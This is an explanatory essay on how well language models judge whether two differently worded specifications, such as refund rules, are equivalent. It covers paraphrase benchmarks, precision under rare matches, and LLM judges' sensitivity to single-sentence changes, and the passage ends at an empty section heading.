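# How reliably language models judge whether two differently worded specifications mean the same thing

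## What it means for two specifications to say the same thing

A specification is a text used to decide cases. For example, a shop's refund rule determines who gets money back, an insurance clause determines which losses the insurer pays for, and the rules attached to a forecasting question determine which events count as a yes. People working separately often write specifications for the same purpose in different words, and someone then has to check whether two texts mean the same thing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, increasingly do this work. The model reads both texts and returns "same" or "different", or a similarity score. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

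Whether the judge is right depends on what "same" means. The word covers several standards, and on real texts they come apart.

### Cases and verdicts

The strictest standard treats a specification as a function that takes a possible case and returns a verdict. In *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, Gebele and Matthes (2026) apply this approach to prediction markets, where people bet on future events. They model the text of a market m as a function r from Ω, the set of all possible outcomes, to {yes, no}. The outcomes that r maps to "yes" form the market's yes-region, f(m). The same definition works outside betting. For a refund rule, Ω is the set of all purchases and returns that could take place.

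Two specifications a and b can then stand in one of three relations. They are operationally equivalent if f(a) = f(b), meaning that they give the same verdict on every case. They are subset-related if every yes-case of a is also a yes-case of b but not the reverse, as with a bet on J.D. Vance winning the 2028 US presidential election and a bet on any Republican winning it. Gebele and Matthes label all other pairs "independent", which is a little misleading because some of these pairs are not independent. "Refund if unopened" and "refund if returned within 30 days" share many yes-cases, though each also has some of its own. "Refund if unopened" and "refund if opened" share none, but anyone who knows the verdict under one knows the verdict under the other.

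Nobody can write out Ω for a real rule. Gebele and Matthes only approximate the yes-regions, by having a language model read the market descriptions. Without Ω, it is easier to prove that two specifications differ than that they mean the same thing. One separating case proves a difference, and anyone can check it. Failing to find such a case proves little, unless there are few enough cases to check them all or somebody can write a proof that covers every case.

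### Four standards of sameness

Most people who call two texts "the same" mean something weaker than equal yes-regions. The table lists four standards from loose to strict.

| Standard | What has to hold | A pair that meets it and fails the next |
|---|---|---|
| Same topic | Both texts concern the same subject | Christian priests must study Persian / "Christian clergymen don't read the bible" |
| Paraphrase | Readers accept that the two mean about the same | Girls everywhere have a higher chance of a good school education / "Girls get a good school education everywhere" |
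| Entailment both ways | A reader who trusts either text would infer the other | "Send it back within 30 days for a refund" / "Refund on anything we get back within 30 days" |
| Same verdict in every possible case | No case separates the two | (Meets all four: "at least 18 years old" / "not under 18") |

The pairs about priests and about girls come from *Annotating and analyzing the interactions between meaning relations* (Gold, Kovatchev and Zesch, 2019), in which ten crowd workers answered each question about each of 520 sentence pairs. On a scale from 0 to 5, the workers rated the similarity of the pair about priests at 0.9 on average and the pair about girls at 4.7. For the pair about girls, 80% agreed that the sentences have approximately the same meaning. Most also said, correctly, that neither sentence makes the other true, because having a higher chance of getting something is different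 from getting it.

*A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis, 2009) defines paraphrases as texts that convey the same or almost the same information. In the survey's example, most people would accept "Wonderworks Ltd. is the constructor of the new bridge" as a paraphrase of "Wonderworks Ltd. constructed the new bridge", even though a firm can be the constructor of a bridge it has not finished. The survey notes that work in the field usually ignores such distinctions, but this one would matter in a contract that pays the builder on completion.

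Entailment seems like a natural way to define sameness of meaning. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, so two texts that entail each other should have the same content. Researchers use this as a working test. For example, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda AI*, had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, group chatbot answers by meaning by checking entailment in both directions.

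Gold and colleagues could measure how far mutual entailment departs from paraphrase, because their workers judged the relations separately. A relation counted when at least 60% of the workers saw it. Of the 160 pairs that counted as paraphrases, 64% entailed each other, 28% entailed in one direction only, and 8% in neither. Some of the shortfall in mutual entailment is surely noise, since the workers agreed with one another less about entailment than about paraphrase. The sentences were also everyday claims about schooling, technology and languages, so I would not apply the 64% to contracts. The finding that mutual entailment is the stricter standard is more believable than the size of the gap, because 94% of the pairs that entailed each other were also paraphrases. The exceptions include "Reading the Bible requires studying Latin" and "The Bible is written in Latin", which the workers judged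 to entail each other without having the same content.

In 73% of the paraphrase pairs, the workers also found one sentence more specific than the other. They all accepted "Speaking more than one language can be useful" and "Languages are beneficial in life" as paraphrases. In a job requirement, the words "more than one" would exclude every applicant who speaks only one language.

Two specifications can entail each other and still lead to different verdicts in some cases. Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis give a logical definition of paraphrase in which φ₁ and φ₂ are the meanings of two texts and B is the background knowledge that all readers share. The texts are paraphrases, in this idealised sense, if φ₁ and B together imply φ₂, and φ₂ and B together imply φ₁. The result can therefore depend on what B contains. The two refund sentences in the table, for example, imply each other only if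 B includes "parcels arrive on the day people post them". They concede that it may be unclear whether some piece of knowledge belongs in B. The everyday definition of entailment leaves a second gap, because it requires only that a reader would "most likely" draw the inference. An inference that holds in 97 cases out of 100 meets that definition, but people may end up disputing the other three.

For specifications, then, B should contain only what holds in every case that could arise. With that restriction, entailment both ways and operational equivalence coincide. (Even this can prove too much: as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hyperintensionality* (2021) explains, two claims can be true in exactly the same possible circumstances and still differ in content, which matters for mathematical statements.)

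### Two refund rules

The refund sentences in the table can be written as two rules that count days from the purchase, with the day of purchase as day 0. Under the posting rule, a customer gets a refund if they post the item within 30 days. Under the receipt rule, they get one if the item reaches the shop within 30 days. The post usually takes three days.

| Case | Posting rule | Receipt rule |
|---|---|---|
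| Posted day 10, arrives day 13 | refund | refund |
| Posted day 27, arrives day 30 | refund | refund |
| Posted day 28, arrives day 31 | refund | no refund |
| Posted day 30, arrives day 33 | refund | no refund |
| Posted day 12, lost in the post | refund | no refund |
| Posted day 31, arrives day 34 | no refund | no refund |

The two rules differ only on parcels that leave the customer by day 30 but have not reached the shop by then. A parcel cannot arrive before somebody posts it, so the parcels that satisfy the receipt rule are a subset of those that satisfy the posting rule.

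If the post takes three days, the rules give different verdicts on returns posted on days 28, 29 and 30, and on the occasional parcel that gets lost. If customers posted their returns evenly over the 31 permitted days, the verdicts would differ on about one return in ten. The true share is probably higher, because people tend to leave returns to the last minute. A judge that tries only a typical return, such as one posted on day 10, finds no difference. It also has to try the edge cases, the unusual cases on which similar specifications may give different verdicts, which here are mostly returns posted just before the deadline.

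Whether two specifications are equivalent also depends on which cases can arise. Suppose the shop takes returns only over the counter, and counts handing an item over as posting it. Sending and receiving then happen on the same day, so no return can satisfy one rule and break the other. The two rules are operationally equivalent, although their wording hasn't changed. A judge given only the two rules cannot determine whether the shop works this way.

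### When the text is vague

Unlike the rules discussed so far, many texts don't give a single verdict in every case. The standard example is the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart's rule against vehicles in a public park. According to Schauer (*New York University Law Review*, vol. 83, 2008), Hart meant it mainly as a reply to the legal realists, who stressed how much legal rules leave undetermined. Hart thought many of them were obsessed with hard appeal cases at the edges of the law. Anyone would count a car as a vehicle, but a scooter is less clear. In a version by the legal research project COHUBICOL, a scooter rider decides that the sign covers only vehicles that could endanger passers-by and enters the park, but a police officer reads the same sign and fines the rider.

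Identical words have produced opposite verdicts, so the function that gives the verdict needs another input. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) write the verdict as J(s, T(C)), where s is the situation, C is the set of rules and T is the strategy for interpreting them, such as reading them narrowly or according to their purpose. They took 56 rules from Anthropic's principles for its Claude models and asked five openly available models whether chatbot replies complied with each. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the situations. For two of those rules, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85% of situations. A single dissenting model was enough to count as disagreement, and the models were mid-sized ones that newer models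 have since surpassed. Still, it is hard to see how a better model could find the single correct reading of a phrase like that.

Larger models have the same trouble with a much more detailed text. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro OpenAI's full specification of how its models should behave, and asked each to mark replies as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. Any two of the three agreed about 70% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.42. Much of the disagreement came from different readings of the specification's principles. The replies were to situations the researchers had generated to force a choice between two values, so agreement may well be higher on ordinary requests.

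People tend not to notice when others read a text differently. Solan, Rosenblatt and Osherson, in *False consensus bias in contract interpretation*, tested laypeople and judges on insurance scenarios that courts had decided inconsistently. False consensus bias is the mistaken belief that one's own view is the predominant one. Waldon, Brodsky and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting consensus in legal document interpretation*, likewise found that readers overestimate how many others share their reading of a contract, and that actual agreement varies widely from clause to clause. One clause, for example, covers damage to "car accessories", which may or may not include a GPS device that was in the car. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, put 138 insurance items of this sort to 15 language models, the newest of which are now well behind the frontier, and found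 that slight changes in the form of the question could reverse a model's answer. Someone writing the answer key for a test of equivalence can have the same false consensus bias, and may mark two clauses "equivalent" because a second reading never occurred to them.

One workable definition of equivalence for vague texts holds the interpreter fixed. Two specifications are equivalent if each reasonable interpreter, applying both, reaches the same verdict in every case. Comparing one person's verdicts under one text with another person's verdicts under the other mixes differences between the texts with differences between the people. For example, two clerks might disagree on a tenth of returns when both apply the same refund rule. If they also disagree on a tenth when one applies that rule and the other applies a second rule, that is no evidence that the rules differ.

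A more generous test can make different rules seem the same. For ambiguous sentences, Androutsopoulos and Malakasiotis consider counting two texts as paraphrases if they match on some *possible* readings. A third shop's sign might say only "Refunds within 30 days", which matches the posting rule on one reading and the receipt rule on another. Both comparisons would pass the test, and someone who combined the results would wrongly conclude that the posting rule and the receipt rule are the same, though the table of cases shows they differ. A system that groups specifications by pairwise matches can make this mistake.

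The better remedy is to state the intended reading in the specification. When He and colleagues told all five models which interpretive strategy to use, the models generally disagreed less about the five most contested rules, though for some rules only a few of the strategies helped. A refund rule can specify its reading in the same way, with a sentence on how to count the 30 days, which is then part of the text that a judge has to compare.

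### Counting the errors

A judge makes a false match when it calls two different specifications the same, and a missed match when it calls two equivalent ones different. If equivalence is the standard, calling a subset-related pair the same is a false match, however close the two texts are. Which error does more harm depends on how a system uses the verdict.

Three rates describe how often the errors happen, and each has a different denominator:

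- Precision is the share of "same" verdicts that are right: true matches ÷ (true matches + false matches).
- Recall is the share of truly equivalent pairs that the judge finds: true matches ÷ (true matches + missed matches).
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-equivalent pairs that the judge wrongly accepts: false matches ÷ all non-equivalent pairs.

A judge with a low false-positive rate can still have low precision when few of the candidate pairs are equivalent. Suppose two organisations each have 100 specifications, and each specification on one list has exactly one equivalent on the other. Of the 10,000 possible pairs, 100 are equivalent. A judge with 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate would correctly flag 95 of those pairs and wrongly flag 198 of the other 9,900, so only about 32% of the pairs it flagged would be equivalent.

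| | Verdict "same" | Verdict "different" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Non-equivalent pairs | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Of the 293 pairs that the judge accepts as having the same meaning, 95 do, a precision of 32%. The judge gives the correct verdict on 98% of all pairs, but this accuracy is uninformative because a program that always answers "different" would score 99%.

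The general formula, with r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for the share of candidate pairs that are equivalent, is

precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π)).

On a test set where half the pairs are equivalent, the same judge has a precision of 98%. With 1,000 specifications on each list instead of 100, only one pair in 1,000 is equivalent, and its precision drops to about 4.5%. To reach 90% precision in the original example at the same recall, the judge would have to cut its false-positive rate from 2% to about 0.1%, or about ten false matches among the 9,900 non-equivalent pairs.

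Mussmann, Jia and Liang (2020), in *On the Importance of Adaptive Data Collection for Extremely Imbalanced Pairwise Tasks*, showed the effect on questions from Quora. They trained four language models of the time, far smaller than today's, to recognise duplicate questions. On a roughly balanced test set, the best scored 80.2% on F1, which combines precision and recall. They then evaluated the models on all possible pairs of test questions, where about one pair in 200,000 is a duplicate. With the threshold set to find just 20% of the duplicates, no model got above 3.5% precision. Their counts imply that 3.5% precision corresponds to a false-positive rate of roughly 3 in 100,000, which would be very low on almost any other test.

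Rarity was only one cause of the models' errors. They also accepted pairs that no person would, such as a question about seasonal affective disorder and one about puberty, because their training data contained few unrelated questions. When Mussmann and colleagues chose training pairs adaptively, picking those the model was least certain about, average precision (precision averaged over levels of recall) rose to 32.5%, from 2.4% for the best model trained on the original data.

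A quick filter can reduce the problem by discarding pairs that clearly differ in meaning before they reach the judge, which raises the share of equivalent pairs among those that remain. But the remaining pairs look alike, as the posting rule and the receipt rule do, so a false-positive rate measured on random pairs does not apply to them.

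## What paraphrase benchmarks measure

Most published figures on how well models recognise when two texts mean the same thing come from paraphrase benchmarks, collections of sentence pairs that people have labelled "same" or "different". A model's score is usually the share of pairs on which its label matches theirs. What a high score means therefore depends on how the researchers chose the pairs and what they asked the labellers.

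### Three datasets and their labels

Dolan and Brockett (2005) built one of the earliest collections, the Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus, from two years of online news, as described in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*. They kept sentence pairs that shared at least three words but differed in at least eight. A classifier then selected likely paraphrases, with settings loose enough to include near misses. Two people judged each of the 5,801 final pairs, and a third settled disagreements. In the end, 67% of the pairs were judged "semantically equivalent".

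Both judges accepted a pair of sentences about Charles O. Prince succeeding a Mr. Weill. One says only that Prince "was named as Mr. Weill's successor", while the other adds that Prince was Weill's "longtime confidant", so the first does not entail the second. Dolan and Brockett concede that most of their "equivalent" pairs have a mismatch like this. They explain that requiring each sentence to fully entail the other would have left them with practically identical sentences. The labels therefore follow a loose version of the paraphrase standard. The stricter standard was also harder to apply. When raters had a checkbox for marking that one sentence fully entailed the other, they worked more slowly and agreed with one another less.

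The raters also saw placeholders in place of the days, dates and sums of money in the news stories, so "Claim by 1 March" and "Claim by 31 March" would have looked identical to them. The original strings were restored before release. In one pair that Dolan and Brockett present as a full paraphrase, a buyer pays $23.5 million for a Renoir in one sentence and $23.5 in the other, presumably because someone dropped the word "million".

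Quora Question Pairs, which the question-and-answer site Quora released in 2017, has about 400,000 pairs and a more practical purpose, which is to detect when users post a question that the site already has. Joshua New's *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives the example of "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer question from someone who has to choose between the two languages and wants to know which to start with. The standard is roughly that the same answers would serve both questions. That is close to asking for the same verdict, but the labellers applied it generously. One copy of the dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, labels "How did you feel on your first date?" a duplicate of "How did you feel on your first date and when was it?" Another copy there labels "What is OnePlus One?", a question about a phone, a duplicate of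 "How is oneplus one?"

The mix of pairs is artificial too. Quora's first sample contained far more duplicates than non-duplicates, so Quora added non-duplicates, including pairs of "related questions", according to its release note (reproduced on the data site Baselight). Quora warns in the note that the resulting dataset does not represent the questions people ask on its site.

A model can do well on data like the Quora question pairs by counting shared words. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, found only about 1,000 Quora pairs with the same words in a different order, and 80% of those were paraphrases. They built 108,463 pairs in which word order matters more. A program swapped words of the same type within a sentence, and they used a language model to select the results that sounded natural. Most of these swaps changed the meaning, as when "Can a bad person become good?" became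 "Can a good person become bad?" To get paraphrases with similar word overlap, they translated sentences into German and back.

After training on Quora's question pairs, BERT, then a leading language model, scored over 90% on Quora pairs but only 33% on PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answered "same" would have done about as well. Adding some 12,000 PAWS pairs to BERT's training raised its PAWS score to 85%.

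PAWS labels also follow the paraphrase standard. Five people judged whether each pair was a paraphrase, and Zhang and colleagues kept only pairs on which at least four agreed. In one pair they dropped, the first question is why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second swaps the centuries. Three of the five raters thought the meaning had changed. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) points out that PAWS does not explicitly consider inference. Its labels record whether raters accepted a pair, and nobody asked the raters whether each sentence follows from the other.

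### One model, ten datasets

*PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) reports that large language models did only slightly better than chance on PAWS-X, a multilingual version of PAWS, while much smaller models trained on PAWS did far better. But on pairs that people had graded for similarity, the small models accepted many pairs with plainly different meanings as paraphrases, while the large models' answers seemed sensible.

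They therefore assembled ten datasets. PAWS-X, the Microsoft corpus and a newly labelled set of 338 pairs contain both paraphrases and non-paraphrases. Five contain only non-paraphrases. Three of these (SNLI, ANLI and XNLI) come from entailment tests and use pairs in which one sentence contradicts the other or leaves open whether it is true. The other two (STS and SICK) use pairs that people had rated 3 or lower out of 5 for similarity or relatedness. The last two datasets contain only paraphrases. One has 167 pairs from the guidelines of a project that represents sentence meanings as graphs, and the other has 600 pairs of sentences rewritten for different reading levels.

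Michail and colleagues drew the 338 new pairs from sentence pairs that earlier raters had scored between 4 and 5 for similarity, which indicates nearly identical meaning. A semantics specialist and a student judged each pair separately and disagreed on 56 (a kappa of 0.63). They resolved all but 13 of these disagreements through discussion and marked those 13 pairs "different". Only about a third of the pairs (109 of 338) were judged to be paraphrases.

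The table gives the percentage of wrong answers for a small model trained on PAWS and for Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, with three wordings of the question. The last row is calculated from the label counts.

| Method | PAWS-X | Microsoft corpus | 338 new pairs | Five sets of non-paraphrases | Two sets of paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on PAWS | 15.2 | 33.4 | 54.1 | 30.0 | 18.3 |
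| Llama 3: "paraphrases"? | 44.7 | 23.6 | 56.2 | 9.3 | 11.8 |
| Llama 3: "semantically equivalent"? | 40.7 | 45.9 | 37.6 | 1.2 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3: "expressing the same content"? | 38.1 | 37.5 | 41.7 | 1.6 | 36.4 |
| Always answering "different" | 44.0 | 67.0 | 32.2 | 0 | 100 |

Michail and colleagues report that methods level off at about 60% accuracy on the 338 pairs. Always answering "different" would do better, scoring 68%. Llama's agreement with the two human judges was low, and the small model's was close to zero.

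After training on PAWS, the small model could handle PAWS but little else. It accepted as paraphrases 47% of the STS pairs that people had rated 3 or lower. Michail and colleagues suspected that the training pairs were too uniformly difficult. Replacing a quarter of the difficult non-paraphrases with random sentence pairs lowered the overall error slightly, from 27.5% to 26.3%, but replacing three-quarters raised it to 36.8%. Relabelling the training data with Llama's own answers also made performance worse, and they could not identify the cause.

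Llama's errors depended heavily on how the question was worded. Asking whether two sentences were "semantically equivalent" instead of "paraphrases" cut false matches from 9.3% to 1.2% but raised missed matches from 11.8% to 41.0%. Much of the change was in how readily Llama answered "same", which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Llama made some mistakes with all three wordings, such as rejecting "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl" as a match.

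### Scores for newer models

Llama 3 8B was a small model even in 2024, and Michail and colleagues ran it in compressed form. Nobody appears to have published PAWS scores for the leading models of 2025 or 2026. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (Gogoulou, Zahra and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest test. It gave models a sentence and two rewordings and asked which rewording did not follow from the original. Most of the bad rewordings contained a deliberate change, such as a different number or date, a negation or an added detail. On 119 English examples, Llama 3 70B averaged an F1 of 0.86 over six prompts, ranging from 0.69 to 0.94. A much smaller model built to detect entailment scored 0.90.

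Those errors are closer to the ones that matter in a specification, but the task is easier than judging whether two specifications mean the same thing. The model can rely on exactly one of the two rewordings being bad, and it only has to check whether the original implies the rewording. If the original is "it is cold and wet", then "it is cold" counts as good, although a rule that lost one of its two conditions would cover more cases.

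Yes-or-no labels also don't show which change in wording altered the meaning. In *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, Wahle (2025) tries to remedy this by training models to identify the type of each change. Wahle found that the models then got better at spotting Quora duplicates, though even advanced models struggled to identify the types.

### Judges that certify reworded test questions

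Newer models appear as judges in other experiments. Researchers reword a test's questions and retest a model to learn whether its score depends on the exact wording. If a rewording accidentally changes a question's meaning, a model that rightly changes its answer will look unreliable.

Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, had GPT-4o mini write about 265,000 rewordings of multiple-choice questions. Most of the 34 models they tested scored lower on the rewordings than on the originals. The team used no judge to check the rewordings and left manual checks for later. They defend the rewordings mainly on the grounds that models gave more distinct answers to a question as the number of rewordings grew, but adding a rewording can never reduce the number of distinct answers, whatever the rewording means. Average accuracy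 was the same, 54%, on the first and fifth rewordings, which is somewhat more reassuring, though both could have drifted equally from the original.

Two 2026 studies do use judges. In *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4.1-mini rewords the questions. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini are prompted to judge whether the two versions of a question could be used interchangeably and whether they "carry the same assumptions, and admit the same answer". A much smaller entailment model must then score the pair above 0.75 in both directions.

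*Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) looks for rewordings of a question that make a model stray from a document it was given. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, gets a longer list of criteria. Each question must entail the other, and the new one must not omit key information or add irrelevant information, and must be one that "would result in the same correct answer". No second model checks that the entailment holds in both directions.

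Having the same correct answer is too weak a test by itself, because "What is 2 + 2?" and "How many legs does a horse have?" would pass it. For two specifications to mean the same thing, their answers must also match in cases that have not happened yet. Requiring each question to entail the other would distinguish the two example questions, but entailment is awkward to apply to questions, because they are not true or false. One question can be said to entail another if any complete answer to the first also answers the second, but Sharma and colleagues' prompt does not give the judge this definition.

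People have partly checked both filters. Five annotators reviewed 1,072 rewordings that Faghih and colleagues' filter had accepted, from three of their six tests, and agreed with it on 96.9% to 98.0%, which is an estimate of the filter's precision. Its recall is unknown because Faghih and colleagues report no check of the rewordings it rejected. Wrongly rejecting a rewording does little harm in itself, but if the filter tends to reject those that differ most from the original wording, models will seem more consistent than they would with real users.

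The remaining 2% to 3% can affect a much larger share of questions, because Faghih and colleagues call a model reliable on a question only if it succeeds with every wording. If a question has seven rewordings, and each independently has a 2.3% chance of being a false match (the rate for their school mathematics test), about 15% of questions contain at least one false match. On that test, the median model succeeded with some wordings and failed with others on about 20% of questions. False matches could account for some of this, though a changed question doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. They could not plausibly explain the corresponding figure of 55% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions.

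Sharma and colleagues had two people review 150 examples. The judge's precision was 82% and its recall 88% against one reviewer's labels, and 89% and 81% against the other's. The two reviewers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.63, no better than either agreed with the judge. One likely reason for the lower precision is that a search for rewordings that change a model's answer will also find some that change the question's meaning. For example, the paper pairs "What was the initial suspected cause of the 2017 Pohang earthquake?" with the rewording "What was the leading theory for what triggered the 2017 Pohang earthquake?" According to the accompanying document, suspicion first fell on one fault and the Korean weather agency later named another, so the two questions may well have different answers.

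### From paraphrases to specifications

A low score on PAWS would be a good reason to distrust a model's judgments about specifications. A model that cannot distinguish a bad person becoming good from a good person becoming bad may also confuse "the buyer compensates the seller" with "the seller compensates the buyer". A high score is much weaker evidence that the model's judgments are reliable, because paraphrase benchmarks contain little of what makes specifications difficult.

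The Microsoft pairs are single sentences of 5 to 40 words, whereas a specification can run to several pages and differ from another in one exception near the end. The Microsoft raters could not see deadlines and amounts, which often decide real cases. PAWS leaves out the pairs that readers disagreed about most, although contract disputes are often about such wording. When labels remain contested, as with the 338 pairs, a higher score may only mean that a model shares the labellers' preferences.

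The benchmarks also contain far too many equivalent pairs. These make up 67% of the Microsoft corpus and 44% of the main part of PAWS, whereas nearly all pairs in a real search for duplicates differ, as Mussmann and colleagues point out. The effect on precision can be calculated from Llama 3's error rates on the PARAPHRASUS sets that contain only paraphrases or only non-paraphrases. If two-thirds of the candidate pairs are equivalent, precision is 95% when the model is asked about "paraphrases" and 99% when it is asked about "semantically equivalent" sentences. If one pair in a hundred is equivalent, precision falls to 9% and 33%. The model misses 41% of the true matches with the stricter "semantically equivalent" question and 12% with the looser one. The looser question ranks first on PARAPHRASUS because the overall score gives the two kinds of error equal weight.

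## How a model's similarity score responds to one changed sentence

*Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues, 2026) tested how seven language models compare two documents that differ in a single sentence. The models were asked for a similarity score from 0 to 100 instead of a verdict of "same" or "different".

### The experiment

The researchers started from 40,003 Wikipedia articles of at least 30 sentences. In each article, a program took the middle sentence, or one near it, and changed it in one of three ways:

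- It inserted a negation, so that "Caesar was a Roman general" became "Caesar was not a Roman general".
- It swapped "and" with "or".
- It replaced a name, place or date with another of the same type from the same article. In the paper's illustration, Cleopatra becomes a descendant of a dynasty founded by Cleopatra.

The program then extracted the changed sentence along with zero to nine sentences before it and zero to nine after it. The resulting documents were 1 to 19 sentences long, with 100 combinations of length and position. In a second set, the surrounding sentences came from a randomly chosen article. Each model compared the altered document with a copy that differed only in the changed sentence. Seven models, three kinds of change, two kinds of surroundings and 100 combinations of length and position make 4,200 settings, each with at least 100 scored pairs.

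The question in the prompt was about "underlying semantic concepts and ideas", and the scale had four bands. The top band, 76 to 100, was for documents with identical or nearly identical meaning.

### What moved the scores

All seven models lowered their similarity scores most for negation, less for replaced names and least for the and/or swap, in both kinds of context. The size of each reduction varied widely between models, even those from the same company. The table compares two OpenAI models, the older GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.6 Sol.

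| | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for a single sentence and its negation | 18 | 52 |
| Gap between the average scores for and/or swaps and for negations, original surroundings | 37 points | 5 to 6 points |
| Extra penalty when the change comes in the first half, original surroundings | up to 5.3 points | about 1 point at most |
| Pairs of 15 to 19 sentences, one of them negated, that score 90 or more | 16% | 99% |

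Every model's average score rose as the text got longer. If the score were the share of unchanged sentences, one change in 19 would give about 95. With the original surrounding text, GPT-5.6 Sol, its sibling GPT-5.6 Terra and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored above that share at every length, while GPT-4o scored below it at nearly every length. When the negated sentence was in the middle of 19 sentences, GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to 100.

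The position of the change made little difference to most models' scores, but GPT-4o's differed by up to 16.5 points depending on whether the changed sentence came first or last. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, scored early changes up to 6 points lower than late ones. In a rule, an exception in the last sentence counts as much as one in the first.

Unrelated surrounding text raised the scores in 19 of the 21 combinations of model and change, by as much as 9.7 points. Aksoy and colleagues suggest that related text gives the altered sentence something to contradict. For example, a statement that O'Hare airport is not busier than Midway contradicts an article describing O'Hare as an airline hub, but not one about the film *Goodfellas*. If they are right, scores will be least sensitive to changes in provisions that stand alone, such as a deadline that no other sentence mentions.

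The wording of the prompt also had some effect on the scores. The researchers reran the experiment on Gemma with a stricter scale adapted from the STS similarity benchmark, whose top level is for documents that are "completely equivalent, as they mean the same thing". Gemma's average score for negated pairs fell from 81 to 64, but it still put 75% of the and/or pairs in the top level, most often with a score of 98.

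Another method was meant to make the comparison more objective. Gemma listed the facts in each document as triples of subject, relation and object, and a program calculated how much the two lists overlapped. This worked badly because Gemma often listed different triples for the same text on different passes. Pairs of identical documents scored only 58 on average, and an altered pair outscored an identical pair of the same length about 40% of the time.

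### Why a high score does not mean "same"

Aksoy and colleagues measured how scores change, not whether they are correct, so their results don't show that the scores are wrong. A 19-sentence document with one altered sentence is very similar to the original, and in an encyclopedia, an "or" in place of an "and" often reads as a slip that leaves the gist intact. The experiment also included no contracts, requirements or other specifications.

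In a specification, though, changing one "and" to "or" can change what the parties owe each other. Suppose a shop's returns page has 19 sentences, one of which requires customers to bring the receipt and the original packaging. A second shop uses the same page but changes that "and" to "or". If 60% of customers bring the receipt and 50% bring the packaging, independently of each other, the first shop refunds 30% of them and the second refunds 80%. The two pages are subset-related, and they lead to different outcomes for half of all returns. Now suppose a third shop copies the first page but changes "We opened in 1987" to "We did not open in 1987". No refund depends on that sentence, so the first and third pages are operationally equivalent. Going by the averages in the experiment, all seven models would probably give the third page a lower similarity score against the first page than they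 would give the second.

No cut-off on the similarity score can reliably show whether two specifications mean the same thing, because the score measures how much has changed, while the verdict depends on whether the change alters what the specification requires in any case. If GPT-5.6 Sol did the scoring, a cut-off of 90 would accept almost every long document with a negated sentence as equivalent to the original. A cut-off near 100 would catch more of these documents, but it would probably also reject many rewordings that keep the meaning. Aksoy and colleagues did not score such rewordings, so the number it would reject is unknown.

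Similarity also lacks the logical structure of equivalence. A refund rule with a 30-day limit is very similar to one with a 31-day limit, which is very similar to one with a 32-day limit, and so on up to 60. Any cut-off loose enough to accept each step links the 30-day rule to the 60-day rule. The psychologist Amos Tversky showed in 1977 that people may also judge a to be more similar to b than b is to a. *Semantic Conditional Similarity (SCS)* (2026) takes this result as a starting point.

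Similarity is still useful for finding candidate pairs. Gebele and Matthes found that embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers for quick search, placed equivalent prediction markets closest together, but placed markets only slightly further apart when the outcomes that resolve one to yes were a subset of the other's. They therefore used embeddings only to shortlist pairs, and used a language model to compare the outcomes that resolve each market to yes.

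The best evidence that asking a model for a verdict works better than measuring similarity comes from biology. In *Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments*, Byun, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared hypotheses about unexpected laboratory findings, each written as a chain of causes from a first molecular event to the observed result. In some copies of the hypotheses, they changed only the wording or used other names for the same molecules, and in others they replaced one link in the chain. Claude Opus 4.6 then judged whether each pair described the same mechanism.

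The judge and two similarity measures, one based on shared words and the other on embeddings, accepted every rewording as the same. Their results differed when the edit replaced only the first event in the chain. The judge marked 83% of these pairs as different, while the embedding measure marked 8% and the shared-words measure marked none at the cut-offs the team had chosen.

Most of the judge's advantage depended on its instructions. Given only the question of whether the mechanisms were the same or different, the judge detected 38% of the replaced first events. The 83% detection rate came from a prompt with written criteria for sameness. When the prompt also required separate comparisons of the first event, the route and the outcome before the verdict, the judge detected 96% and still accepted all the rewordings.

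The judge did much worse when the middle link was replaced, calling only 13% of those pairs different with the written criteria and 21% with the separate comparisons. Some of these verdicts may be defensible, because the criteria included an instruction to tolerate differences in detail. A judge of specifications would need stricter criteria, since any condition in the middle of a rule can decide a case. Nobody appears to have tested whether asking for a case that the two rules decide differently ("describe a return that one rule refunds and the other does not") catches more differences than asking for a score on the same pairs.

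### Swapping, repeating and chaining

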